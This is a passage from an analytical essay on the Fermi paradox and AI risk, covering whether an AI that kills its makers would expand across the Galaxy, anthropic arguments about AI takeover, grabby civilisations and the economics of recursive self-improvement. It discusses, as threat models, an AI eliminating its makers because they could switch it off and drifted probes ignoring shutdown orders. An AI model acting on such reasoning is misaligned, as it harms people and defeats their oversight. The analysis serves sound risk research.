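An AI could kill its makers and then never leave its planet, though the combination would be odd. It might have a goal it could achieve on one planet, such as keeping a particular machine running, and kill its makers only because they could switch the machine off. But the same reasoning would give it a reason to expand, since visitors from another star could switch the machine off too, and its own star will eventually burn out. An AI would stay put only if it had no use for more matter and didn't care about remote risks or the distant future.

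Garrett's scenario fits this reply badly. His superintelligence gets rid of living beings because they take up energy and space it could use for computation. An AI with that motive would also have a use for the energy of other stars.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov offers a different reason why civilizations might stay at home. According to Ivliev, Popov argued in May 2026 that civilizations will become too complex for their members to manage and will hand more of their large decisions to AI. If the wish to fill the Galaxy comes mainly from prestige or romance, a rational AI would drop the project. On this view, AI could be the reason for the silence even though the civilizations that built it are living comfortably at home.

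Ivliev accepts the point about prestige but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. A civilization that wants to survive has a reason to put backups around other stars. He writes the condition as

pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would finish a civilization confined to one place, V is the value it sets on its survival, and c is the cost of the backups as a share of its energy budget. That share is minute. For a civilization that uses 10¹⁶ watts, one of his probes a year would take about one part in seven billion of its energy. If it valued survival as much as its whole energy budget, backups would be worthwhile even if p were one in a billion.

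However, the formula leaves out the danger of the backups themselves. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that uncontrolled self-replicating probes could become an infection of the Galaxy. Let s be the chance that a backup would work when needed, and r the chance that the backups turn on the civilization that sent them. If energy costs almost nothing, the condition becomes

s × p > r

and cheap energy no longer decides the matter. Ivliev expects AI to keep replication slow and to retain the power to shut down any probe. But an order to shut down takes a century to travel 100 light-years, and a machine whose goals had drifted might ignore it. A cautious AI could reasonably decide that the safest number of distant copies is zero.

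So Popov's conclusion is easier to defend than his argument from prestige suggests, but it still has to hold for almost every AI. AIs that agreed on how to reason could still disagree about what to value or how large p and r are, and a single old civilization that judged the risks differently could seed a large part of the Galaxy.

### AI that spreads without being noticed

Ivliev thinks successful civilizations expand, but quietly. Their probes would be small, hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely and replicate only within limits. Such a network could be almost impossible to see from a distance. If a billion probes each ran on one square kilometre of sunlight as strong as it is near Earth, together they would give off about one 280-millionth as much energy as the Sun.

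Loud expansion would be easier to detect because of its waste heat. If a civilization captured most of the starlight in its galaxy, that galaxy would look dim in visible light and bright in the mid-infrared. The G-HAT survey searched for this pattern in data from WISE, an infrared space telescope. In 2015 the team reported that none of about 100,000 galaxies was turning more than 85 percent of its starlight into mid-infrared heat.

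This is good evidence against AIs that convert whole galaxies to their purposes, at least in the galaxies surveyed. But the search did not rule out a civilization that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight, because dust warmed by young stars produces the same glow. It was even less able to rule out a civilization that had settled a few thousand stars, or a network of small probes.

Ivliev rejects the idea that every advanced civilization would refuse to expand, because one exception would disprove it. The same objection applies to the idea that expanding civilizations are quiet. If they were common, every one of them would have to stay quiet, and one that wanted more computing power than small probes could provide would be visible.

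Even a slow-growing AI could fill the galaxy. If it started with one star system and doubled that number only once every 26 million years, it would have all 250 billion of the Milky Way's stars within a billion years. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that slower-growing civilizations could be just as intelligent and technologically capable as faster-growing ones. But to stay inconspicuous for a billion years, an AI would have to stop growing almost completely.

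Quiet probes should also have reached the Solar System. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) calls it an undeniable fact that extraterrestrials are not obviously present here, but a dead probe on an asteroid would not be obvious. Centauri Dreams (2026) notes that much of the Solar System remains unsearched. One project uses AI models to look for artifacts in images of the Moon's surface, and they have already picked out debris from human missions.

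Ivliev grants that probes may be here unnoticed, but he prefers the simpler explanation that no old civilization near enough ever became able to send them. He calls the stage at which a civilization could do so "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning that it can maintain and extend industry beyond its home planet with AI in charge of design, repair and replication. He guesses that humanity is roughly 50 to 200 years away from it.

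A filter just before a civilization could build industry in space would account for the missing probes, quiet or loud, but it would have to stop the AI as well as its makers. An AI that killed its makers a decade before they reached that point might build the industry itself, and Ivliev's arguments for sending backups would then apply to the AI.

### AI that waits or hides

An AI might also have expanded already and gone to sleep. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed this under the name "aestivation", which is what biologists call dormancy during a hot season. The idea rests on a law of physics. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T costs at least

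E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant. The universe cools as it expands, so if the temperature fell to a thousandth of its present value, the same energy would pay for a thousand times as many erasures. A civilization that cared only about its total amount of computation might therefore save its resources for the far future.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting has no particular advantage. Today's universe has plenty of places besides the cold background of space where a computer can dump its waste entropy, and they work as well now as they will later.

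Even if an AI did benefit from waiting, the sky wouldn't necessarily look empty. Stars radiate energy that a sleeping AI would want later, so it would have a reason to collect their fuel or shut them down first. It would also need guards to stop less patient civilizations from taking its stars. An AI that only wanted to sleep on its home planet would avoid these problems, but it would lose nearly all the benefit of waiting.

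In other proposals, civilizations hide on purpose. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) discusses the zoo hypothesis, which holds that extraterrestrials are already widespread but hide from us. In the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, all civilizations keep quiet because any other might destroy them. But hiding is a poor defence for a civilization on one planet. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and a good enough telescope could have detected it at any time since. An AI that feared attack would be safer if it spread to many places, even if it stayed quiet in each.

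A civilization, or the AI that replaced it, could have filled the Galaxy with probes that destroy any new civilization before it expands. Earth's survival doesn't rule this out, because the probes might ignore microbes and wait for radio signals or starships. But at least one civilization must have passed the filter for the probes to have spread. They would then destroy later civilizations whether or not those civilizations' own AI was dangerous.

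One advantage of hostile probes as an explanation is that a single cause would silence everyone, so millions of separate AIs would not each have to go silent independently.

### Ten silent civilizations

Simple arithmetic makes clear how much that matters. Assume, for the sake of example, that the outcomes that leave a single civilization silent have a combined probability of 27 percent. For one civilization, then, silence would be unremarkable. If n civilizations meet their fates independently, the probability that all of them are silent is

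P = 0.27ⁿ

For ten civilizations, this is about 2 in a million. For 100 million independent civilizations to have even odds of all staying silent, each could have at most about a 1 in 144 million chance of becoming visible.

The obvious reply is that the fates may not be independent. Every civilization lives under the same laws of physics, and every superintelligence might find the same decisive argument against sending probes. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some common cause silences everyone. If no such cause exists, let each civilization be silent with probability q, independently of the rest. Then

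P = 0.10 + 0.90 × qⁿ

With q at about 0.19, a single civilization still has a 27 percent chance of silence, as before.

| Number of civilizations | All silent, if independent | All silent, with a 10% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 0.14% | 10.02% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 10% |

The last column never falls below 10 percent, however many civilizations there are. The exponent therefore counts strongly against a filter made of millions of separate accidents, but only weakly against one that works the same way everywhere.

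The 10 percent is only an illustration, and part of it shouldn't be attributed to AI. If the common cause is that no machine can survive the trip between stars, civilizations would be silent even without AI. AI would explain the silence only if something about advanced AI itself stopped it from expanding, whatever its makers were like and whatever goals they gave it. The best candidate so far is the fear that distant copies would become rivals, but it is far from clear that every AI would have that fear.

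Silence could also mean that nobody else got this far. Suppose it is equally likely that no other civilization has built advanced AI and that ten have. Silence is certain if there are none and has a 10 percent chance if there are ten, so after seeing an empty sky, the chance that ten silent civilizations exist is about 1 in 11. If their fates were independent, it would be about 2 in a million. Both estimates would rise if, as Katja Grace argues from the self-indication assumption, our own existence favours worlds in which many civilizations reach humanity's stage.

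## What an empty sky implies about the danger from AI

A commenter on the forum LessWrong used round numbers to show how an empty sky should change beliefs about our own future. The comment appears below *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a post that doubts the danger of runaway AI. The example assumes that we do not live in a simulation and divides the possibilities into four.

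| Intelligent life is ... | Before looking at the sky | After seeing that it is empty | After also applying SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| common and visible | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| common but invisible | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| common but self-destroying | 5% | 6.25% | 50% |
| rare | 70% | 87.5% | about 0% |

An empty sky rules out the possibility that life is common and visible. The other three possibilities had a combined probability of 80 percent, which must now total 100 percent, so each rises by a quarter of its original value. The probability of widespread self-destruction therefore rises only from 5 to 6.25 percent. Rare life explains the silence just as well and was far more probable to begin with.

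The commenter favours rarity because there is little evidence about how likely the early steps are. The origin of life or of complex cells could easily be unlikely enough to reduce the number of civilisations by many factors of ten. Nuclear war or engineered diseases could do so only if they destroyed nearly every civilisation. Someone who initially put 65 percent on self-destruction and 10 percent on rarity would raise self-destruction to 81 percent after taking the empty sky into account.

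The last column of the table depends on a disputed rule about how to treat your own existence as evidence.

### Grace's three worlds

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an experimenter creates one person (tails) or two (heads), and you know only that the experiment created you. Under SIA, heads is twice as likely as tails. Under the rival self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in a chosen class, and heads and tails remain equally likely.

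Katja Grace applied SIA to the Great Filter in 2010. She imagined three possible worlds, each with three planets and three stages of life: an early stage, our own stage and a colonizing stage. In every world, exactly one planet reaches the colonizing stage, and the worlds differ only in where the other two stop.

| Where the filter lies | Planets that reach the early stage | Planets that reach our stage | Planets that colonize | Total |
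|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the early stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| between the early stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| after our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

If the worlds start out equally likely, SIA weights them by their total populations, 3 : 5 : 7. You also know that you are at the middle stage, which holds 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 of those populations. Multiplying the weights by these fractions gives 1 : 1 : 3, so the probability of a late filter rises from 33 to 60 percent.

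The totals cancel. If N is the number of observers in a world and n the number in your situation, then

N × (n / N) = n

and only n matters. With a million planets instead of three, the ratio becomes 1 : 1 : 1,000,000, and a late filter is all but certain. In *Very Bad News*, Hanson accepted that, given a great filter, "self-indication implies doom".

The same weighting lowers the probability of "rare" in the commenter's table. If common life would produce seven times as many civilizations at our stage as rare life would, the probability that life is rare falls from 87.5 to 50 percent. If it would produce a million times as many, the probability falls below one in 100,000.

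SSA gives a milder answer. When every planet at every stage counts as one observer in Grace's worlds with a million planets, the share of observers at our stage is 1/3 if the filter comes first, almost zero if it comes between the early stage and ours, and about 1/2 if it comes after us. The probability of a late filter is then about 60 percent. With Grace's original three planets it is about 45 percent, and with more than a million it stays close to 60. If only civilizations at our own stage belong to the reference class, the three worlds stay equally likely.

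People distrust SIA because it favours theories with more observers so strongly that it can outweigh experimental evidence. Suppose experiments favour one theory of physics over another by a million to one, but the second theory allows a trillion times as many observers. SIA would then favour the second theory by a million to one. The LessWrong commenter also argues that if advanced AI can run vast numbers of simulations of people like us, SIA implies that we are almost certainly in one. AI would then be feasible in the world outside the simulation, but we could conclude little about where that world's filter lies.

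### The same rule and an AI takeover

Later in 2010, Grace applied SIA to the idea of an AI that escapes human control and reshapes the reachable universe to suit its goals. The Great Filter is whatever prevents visible expansion, so such an AI would take Earth all the way through it. Nobody within view seems to have got through. If humanity is about to, the whole filter must lie behind us, and almost nobody else can have reached our stage. SIA counts heavily against our stage being so rare.

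Suppose two hypotheses start at even odds. On the first, civilizations at our stage usually produce an expanding AI, so ours must be the only one to have reached this stage so far. On the second, a million civilizations have reached our stage, and almost all of them failed without leaving a trace. Under SIA, the second hypothesis becomes a million times more likely than the first. SIA therefore predicts a late filter but also makes a takeover by an expanding AI look extremely unlikely.

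This offers no comfort, because it makes silent failure more likely, not survival. Grace notes that SIA also makes peaceful colonization less likely. Her argument counts only against AI that expands, so AI could still cause the silent failure, as in Garrett's nuclear war scenario.

People have drawn a stronger conclusion from the empty sky without using SIA. The post that started the LessWrong discussion, which also appeared as *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, argues that unfriendly AI could not be the most dangerous existential risk because nobody sees any sign of it in space. One reply defends a narrower claim, which Lewis also made, that AI is not a large part of the filter.

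The narrower claim is sound, but the post's conclusion does not follow from it. If intelligent life is rare, humanity may be the first species nearby to come close to building such an AI. Another commenter makes this point and adds that machine intelligence might then be humanity's biggest danger. After the update in the table, the probability that intelligent life is rare is 87.5 percent, and if it is rare, the silence is no evidence about how AI behaves. Someone who put the risk from AI at 10 percent if life is rare has no reason to change that figure after looking at the sky.

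### Whether AIs count as observers

Grace found that under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the forecast depends on whether AIs belong to the reference class, the group you treat yourself as randomly drawn from. If they do, an AI takeover would make humans a tiny minority of all observers, so it would be surprising to find yourself human. If they don't, a takeover would end the class early, so it would be unsurprising to be among the first 100 billion or so humans.

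To see how far apart the answers can be, suppose that a takeover and no takeover are equally likely before any evidence is considered. A takeover would end humanity after 100 billion births and lead to 10¹⁸ AI minds. Without one, 10¹⁴ humans would be born and no AI minds would exist.

| Reference class | Chance of being among the first 100 billion humans, with a takeover | The same chance, without a takeover | Resulting probability of a takeover |
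|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and AIs | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Humans only | certain | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |

The assumptions about AI are the same in both rows. The figures differ only because of a choice about whom to count, and there is no agreed way to make that choice, so neither figure is much use as a forecast.

SIA avoids this particular problem because only the number of people in your situation matters, and both futures contain the same 100 billion early humans. The odds stay even until the calculation includes the number of civilizations at our stage.

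### Why two alarms might be better than one

A strong late filter and an expanding AI are more or less incompatible. If something stops nearly every civilization at our stage, it will probably stop humanity before anyone here builds an AI that fills the Galaxy.

Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, uses Bayesian models to study people who have evidence for two existential risks but know that at most one is real. He concludes that humanity should possibly be more optimistic if it has convincing evidence for both risks than if it has convincing evidence for only one.

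An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the late filter and unfriendly AI each have a 10 percent chance of being real, leaving an 80 percent chance of neither. Suppose also that our methods for detecting such dangers have a 50 percent chance of being sound. Sound methods raise an alarm exactly when a danger is real, while unsound ones raise each alarm half the time regardless.

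If our methods raise an alarm about the late filter alone, the probability that humanity faces neither peril falls from 80 to 57 percent, because the methods may be sound. If they raise alarms about both perils, the methods must be worthless, since at most one peril is real, and the probability returns to 80 percent.

Miller's "possibly" is an important qualification, because the result depends on what people learn from the second alarm. Suppose instead that they already know how good their evidence is, and that each alarm is 20 times as likely if its peril is real. From the same starting point, one alarm cuts the probability of facing neither peril to 28 percent, and a second cuts it to 17 percent.

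His premise also requires an AI that expands. If AI destroys civilizations without visibly expanding afterward, it could itself be the late filter, and evidence for either a late filter or dangerous AI would strengthen the case for the other.

### How surprising the silence is

The arguments so far assume that the empty sky needs explaining. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that it doesn't. They think the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each term of the Drake equation, which treats every term as if it were known with certainty.

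The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes its middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion per star, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations. The probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, 21 percent of the simulated galaxies are empty, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

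Sandberg and colleagues did this for the Drake equation, first by drawing each term at random from other researchers' published estimates, and then by using their own judgement of how uncertain each term is. In the second version, most terms range over one or two factors of ten, and L runs from 100 years to 10 billion. The rate at which life begins on a habitable planet is far less certain. They centred it on one origin of life per planet, which is generous, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 factors of ten, because nobody knows how hard the chemistry is.

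They next updated their own estimates on several versions of the observation that nobody has found anyone.

| | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing from published estimates | 30% | 10% |
| Using their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| After finding nothing at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| After finding nobody within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| After finding no galaxy-wide energy use in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
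| After finding that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

What an empty sky implies for humanity's future depends on which term's estimate it lowers most. The median for the fraction of habitable planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the observation, while the median for L falls by a factor of about two at most. The fraction can fall much further because it was far more uncertain to begin with, whereas the range for L spans only eight orders of magnitude. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether humanity will soon go extinct.

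However, part of this result comes from how they set up the strongest update. Their formula for settlement uses N divided by L, which is the rate at which civilizations appear, so L cancels out. The formula therefore treats civilizations as settlers however briefly they last, and barely allows for an AI that destroys them before they can settle. A rough correction is to add that possibility by hand. Suppose there is a 52 percent chance that intelligent life is rare, a 5 percent chance that it is common but nearly always destroys itself, and a 43 percent chance that it is common and expands. Seeing no one rules out the third case. The probability of widespread self-destruction then rises noticeably, from 5 to 9 percent, but the probability that intelligent life is rare rises from 52 to 91 percent.

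The conclusion also depends on great uncertainty about the past. Sandberg and colleagues say it could change if the past terms were uncertain by fewer than seven factors of ten, or if the fraction of civilizations that become detectable were radically uncertain. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, puts each of five conditional probabilities in the equation between 0.1 and 1, a combined range of only five factors of ten. With that narrower range, we could infer more about the future from the silence.

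But Bertolami's reasons do not establish the limits. He points out that life needs planets and civilizations need complex life. Each stage can require the one before it and still rarely follow from it, just as winning a lottery requires a ticket even though very few tickets win.

Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel raised a different difficulty, that the terms may be correlated. For instance, if life spreads between planets, one successful origin could seed many worlds. Enough correlation would affect the argument about the filter. Sandberg and colleagues tested the effects of life spreading and of sterilizing gamma-ray bursts, and found only modest ones.

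The self-indication assumption (SIA) is a more serious objection to their reassuring conclusion. SIA gives extra weight to hypotheses with more observers, and their probabilities don't include that weighting. Including it would lower the probability that life almost never starts, so broad uncertainty about the origin of life makes a late filter unlikely only for people who reject SIA.

### Expansion that has not reached us yet

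The sky can also look empty because the expanding civilizations are too far away for their light to have arrived. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call such civilizations "grabby" in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. A grabby civilization expands at a fixed speed, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents newcomers like us from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. The definition doesn't require it to be biological, so an AI that killed its makers and spread would qualify.

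Their starting point is that humanity seems to have arrived too early. If life has to pass n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them within a time T is proportional to

Tⁿ

If advanced life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce it. Small stars can outlive the Sun many times over, so most advanced life should appear in the far future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of it should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain humanity's early arrival by arguing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any species that sees an empty sky must appear before then.

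The model has three parameters:

- The number of hard steps comes from the timing of events in Earth's history. They use values from 3 to 12, with 6 in the middle.
- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear comes from today's date, which they treat as a typical date for one to begin.
- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. If grabby civilizations spread slowly, we would probably see huge altered regions, so speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit badly.

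With these values, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. We see none of them because of a selection effect. If civilizations expand at nearly the speed of light, one close enough to see would usually have reached us already, and we would not exist to observe it.

This means that expanding AIs could be quite common in the universe without any being visible from Earth. But the model also limits how often civilizations at our stage go on to expand. Suppose that quiet civilizations last a million years on average, and that each has a chance p of giving rise to a grabby one. Then p must be below about 1 in 10,000 for there to have been even one other quiet civilization in our Galaxy, and below about 1 in 10 million for one to be active here now.

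Garrett's figures imply 100 million past civilizations. If that limit scales in proportion, p would have to be below about one in a trillion. Hanson and colleagues say that such low chances would "bode badly for humanity's future". Some civilizations might choose not to expand, but many would stay quiet because they died out or could not leave.

The alternative is that p is much larger and other civilizations are very rare. If a misaligned AI would usually expand, a high risk of creating one is compatible with an empty sky only in this case. AI could then be extremely dangerous to humanity without explaining the silence.

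Later work has questioned the inputs. In 2025, Mills and colleagues proposed an account of evolution without hard steps, which would remove most of the reason to think humanity is early. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev questions the assumption that expansion would be visible. If machines spread quietly, the lack of a visible frontier is weaker evidence that nothing is expanding. He thinks the model mainly limits how densely such civilizations can be spaced.

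Hanson and colleagues had considered a version of this, in which the altered regions look only slightly different from the rest of the sky. Expansion could then be slower, and astronomers could search for long circular arcs where the regions end. Hanson's group still assumes that people would notice if they were inside such a region, but Ivliev's small, mostly dormant probes might escape notice even there.

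### What to do if a late filter is possible

If a late filter exists, an obvious response is to take more care than usual. *Future filter fatalism* (Shulman, 2012) begins with a story used by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks at his door there.

Carl Shulman argues that other civilizations will have had the same ideas we have. If a million of them reached our stage, one in ten tried strict regulation of AI, and at most one survived, then regulation failed for almost all of the roughly 100,000 that tried it. Our choosing a strategy is evidence that it is common, and therefore that it does not work. Knowing about the Great Filter doesn't help either, since many of the others presumably knew about it too.

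An unusual strategy would have a better chance, but it would have to be unusual across the Galaxy, not just on Earth. Shulman allows that a bizarre fluke might make one available. But it is hard to see how we could recognize such a strategy, since we have no other civilization to compare ourselves with.

The fatalist argument applies only if many other civilisations came before us. Suppose that a safety programme would cut the risk from AI by the same amount in every situation except widespread self-destruction, where it would achieve nothing. If the probability of widespread self-destruction is 6.25 percent, the programme loses 6.25 percent of its value. At the 50 percent implied by SIA, it loses half. Fatalism is a serious reason to give up only for people who are nearly certain that the filter lies ahead.

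The economist Wim Naudé draws a very different policy lesson from the silence. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argues that any advanced civilization we meet will probably be an AI and that it will threaten us even if we make our own AI safe. It might attack because it cannot know our intentions and fears that our technology will overtake its own, or because it wants to take the Solar System's resources before we can use them.

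He supports the fear of attack with a simple game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and an alien civilization that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. If the aliens strike, Earth loses 1 and they gain something by removing a future threat. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The aliens do best by striking, so Earth should not broadcast.

The result depends on the game's payoffs, which assign no benefit to friendly contact and no penalty to attacking. Naudé acknowledges that attacking might no longer be the best move if it could reveal the attacker's position to a third civilization. He also grants that the whole scenario may reflect human habits of thought, and that AIs might prefer to cooperate or avoid one another.

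Naudé recommends developing AI faster as a precaution, along with continued economic growth and more research on the Fermi paradox. He reasons that an alien AI may eventually destroy humanity if we lack advanced AI of our own, and that having it would give us at least a small chance of survival. He also accepts that AI might be the Great Filter and calls this a reason to take the risk from our own AI seriously, which is in tension with his recommendation to develop it faster.

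Even if he is right that humanity will one day need AI to defend itself, that is a weak reason to build it quickly. He cites Hanson's estimate that we would meet an expanding civilization in about 500 million years. If that were the average wait and the chance of a meeting were the same every year, an extra century without advanced AI would add a risk of about 1 in 5 million. Waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from our own AI by more than that.

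Building AI quickly is also probably a common strategy, because rivalry would push many civilizations towards it. So if there is a late filter, a great many of the civilizations it stopped had probably hurried to build AI too.

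## Self-improving AI and how fast it could outrun its makers

Garrett expects a superintelligence to improve itself too fast for anyone to oversee, but he does not work out how fast that would be. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

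This process is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), though it doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a feedback loop that can run through a whole research organization, including its AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers. AI does some of the research that goes into a new model, and the new model then does more of the research or does it better. Each round has to add to the capacity for further improvement, which an AI that only speeds up one component might not do.

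Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an intelligence explosion might not happen even if machines did all the research, because ideas could become harder to find faster than machines became better at finding them.

### The growth equation

Let S be the level of AI software, defined so that doubling S halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. In a standard economic model of research,

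dS/dt = L^λ × S^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour. The return to research effort is λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software:

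L^λ × S^(−β)

If people do all the research, better software does not increase L, so growth slows down unless companies keep hiring. If AI does all of it, better software also supplies more research labour, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI or cleverer ones. If L rises in proportion to S, then

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

and each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

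| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 years | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.3 | 1.23 years | 6.5 years | 30 years |

When λ − β is 0.3, the times shrink so quickly that all the doublings together, however many there are, take only

1 / (1 − 0.812) = 5.3

times as long as the first. Taken literally, this means that software would become infinitely good in 5.3 years. It can't, and the equation must fail as software approaches the best that the chips allow, but S would already have grown a thousandfold after ten doublings. When λ − β is −0.3, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. Progress never quite stops, but there is no explosion.

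Nobody knows which case describes AI, because estimates of software progress vary too widely to settle whether λ is larger or smaller than β. If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes λ equal to β and puts AI on the boundary. They also cite estimates of software progress of tenfold a year, which would make λ about twice β, and 1.5-fold a year for small models, which would make λ little more than a third of β.

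*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, so long as the amount of work done grows faster. AI could make that happen by supplying a great deal of cheap labour. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more research effort to keep up the same rate of progress, but this doesn't rule out AI improving itself quickly.

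### Chips, experiments and waiting

Labour is the only input to research in the equation. But AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a shortage of chips could break the loop.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the loop could keep accelerating without additional chips. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and experiments often need a lot of computing power, but they find possible workarounds for both obstacles. For example, better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips can run more experiments as software improves. A companion study from the research organization Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), simulates this acceleration. It holds computing power constant and lets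 research labour grow in proportion to the level of software, as in the equation above, but counts computing power for experiments as a separate input.

The main dispute is over how much the second input, computing power, matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

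*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. As a rough calculation, suppose that labour therefore accounts for a third of research effort and chips for the rest. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labour raises total effort by only 26 percent, and λ/β falls to a third of its former value. The boundary value of 1 becomes 0.33 and the optimistic value of 2.1 becomes 0.7, so the loop fizzles in both cases. Eth and Davidson could reply that cleverer AI researchers would waste fewer experiments, in which case labour would count for more than a third.

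The number of chips can also grow, because better AI brings in more revenue to buy them. Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider loop to be slower and note that political resistance could interrupt it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Some work also has to happen in sequence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Phil Trammell on how such constraints could delay a technological singularity even after AI research is fully automated. Even a million AI researchers would have to wait for a month-long training run to finish if their next idea depended on its result. Human oversight can also slow progress. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly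 and people did the remaining 10 percent at their old pace, the work as a whole would be only ten times as fast.

AI may also speed up research for a while and then run out of easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lowest ones. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the computing power. An AI that cut one part's use to almost nothing would only about double the efficiency of the whole process, and further progress would depend on the part it could not improve.

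### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes their argument. Only a few thousand people now do research on the most advanced AI, and because AI systems can be copied, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers. In the growth equation, if λ were 0.5, a thousand times as much labour would make progress 32 times as fast, until scarce chips and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it down. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the 22 authors accept that hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could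 stop the explosion.

In July 2025, an expert workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that other researchers see the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Figures from AI companies have since changed considerably. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure warrants some caution.

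OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents working alone now complete 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

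These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues try to link the two using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating, even without more staff or chips, if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated their productivity. But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may have added more per point.

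### A doubling at Anthropic

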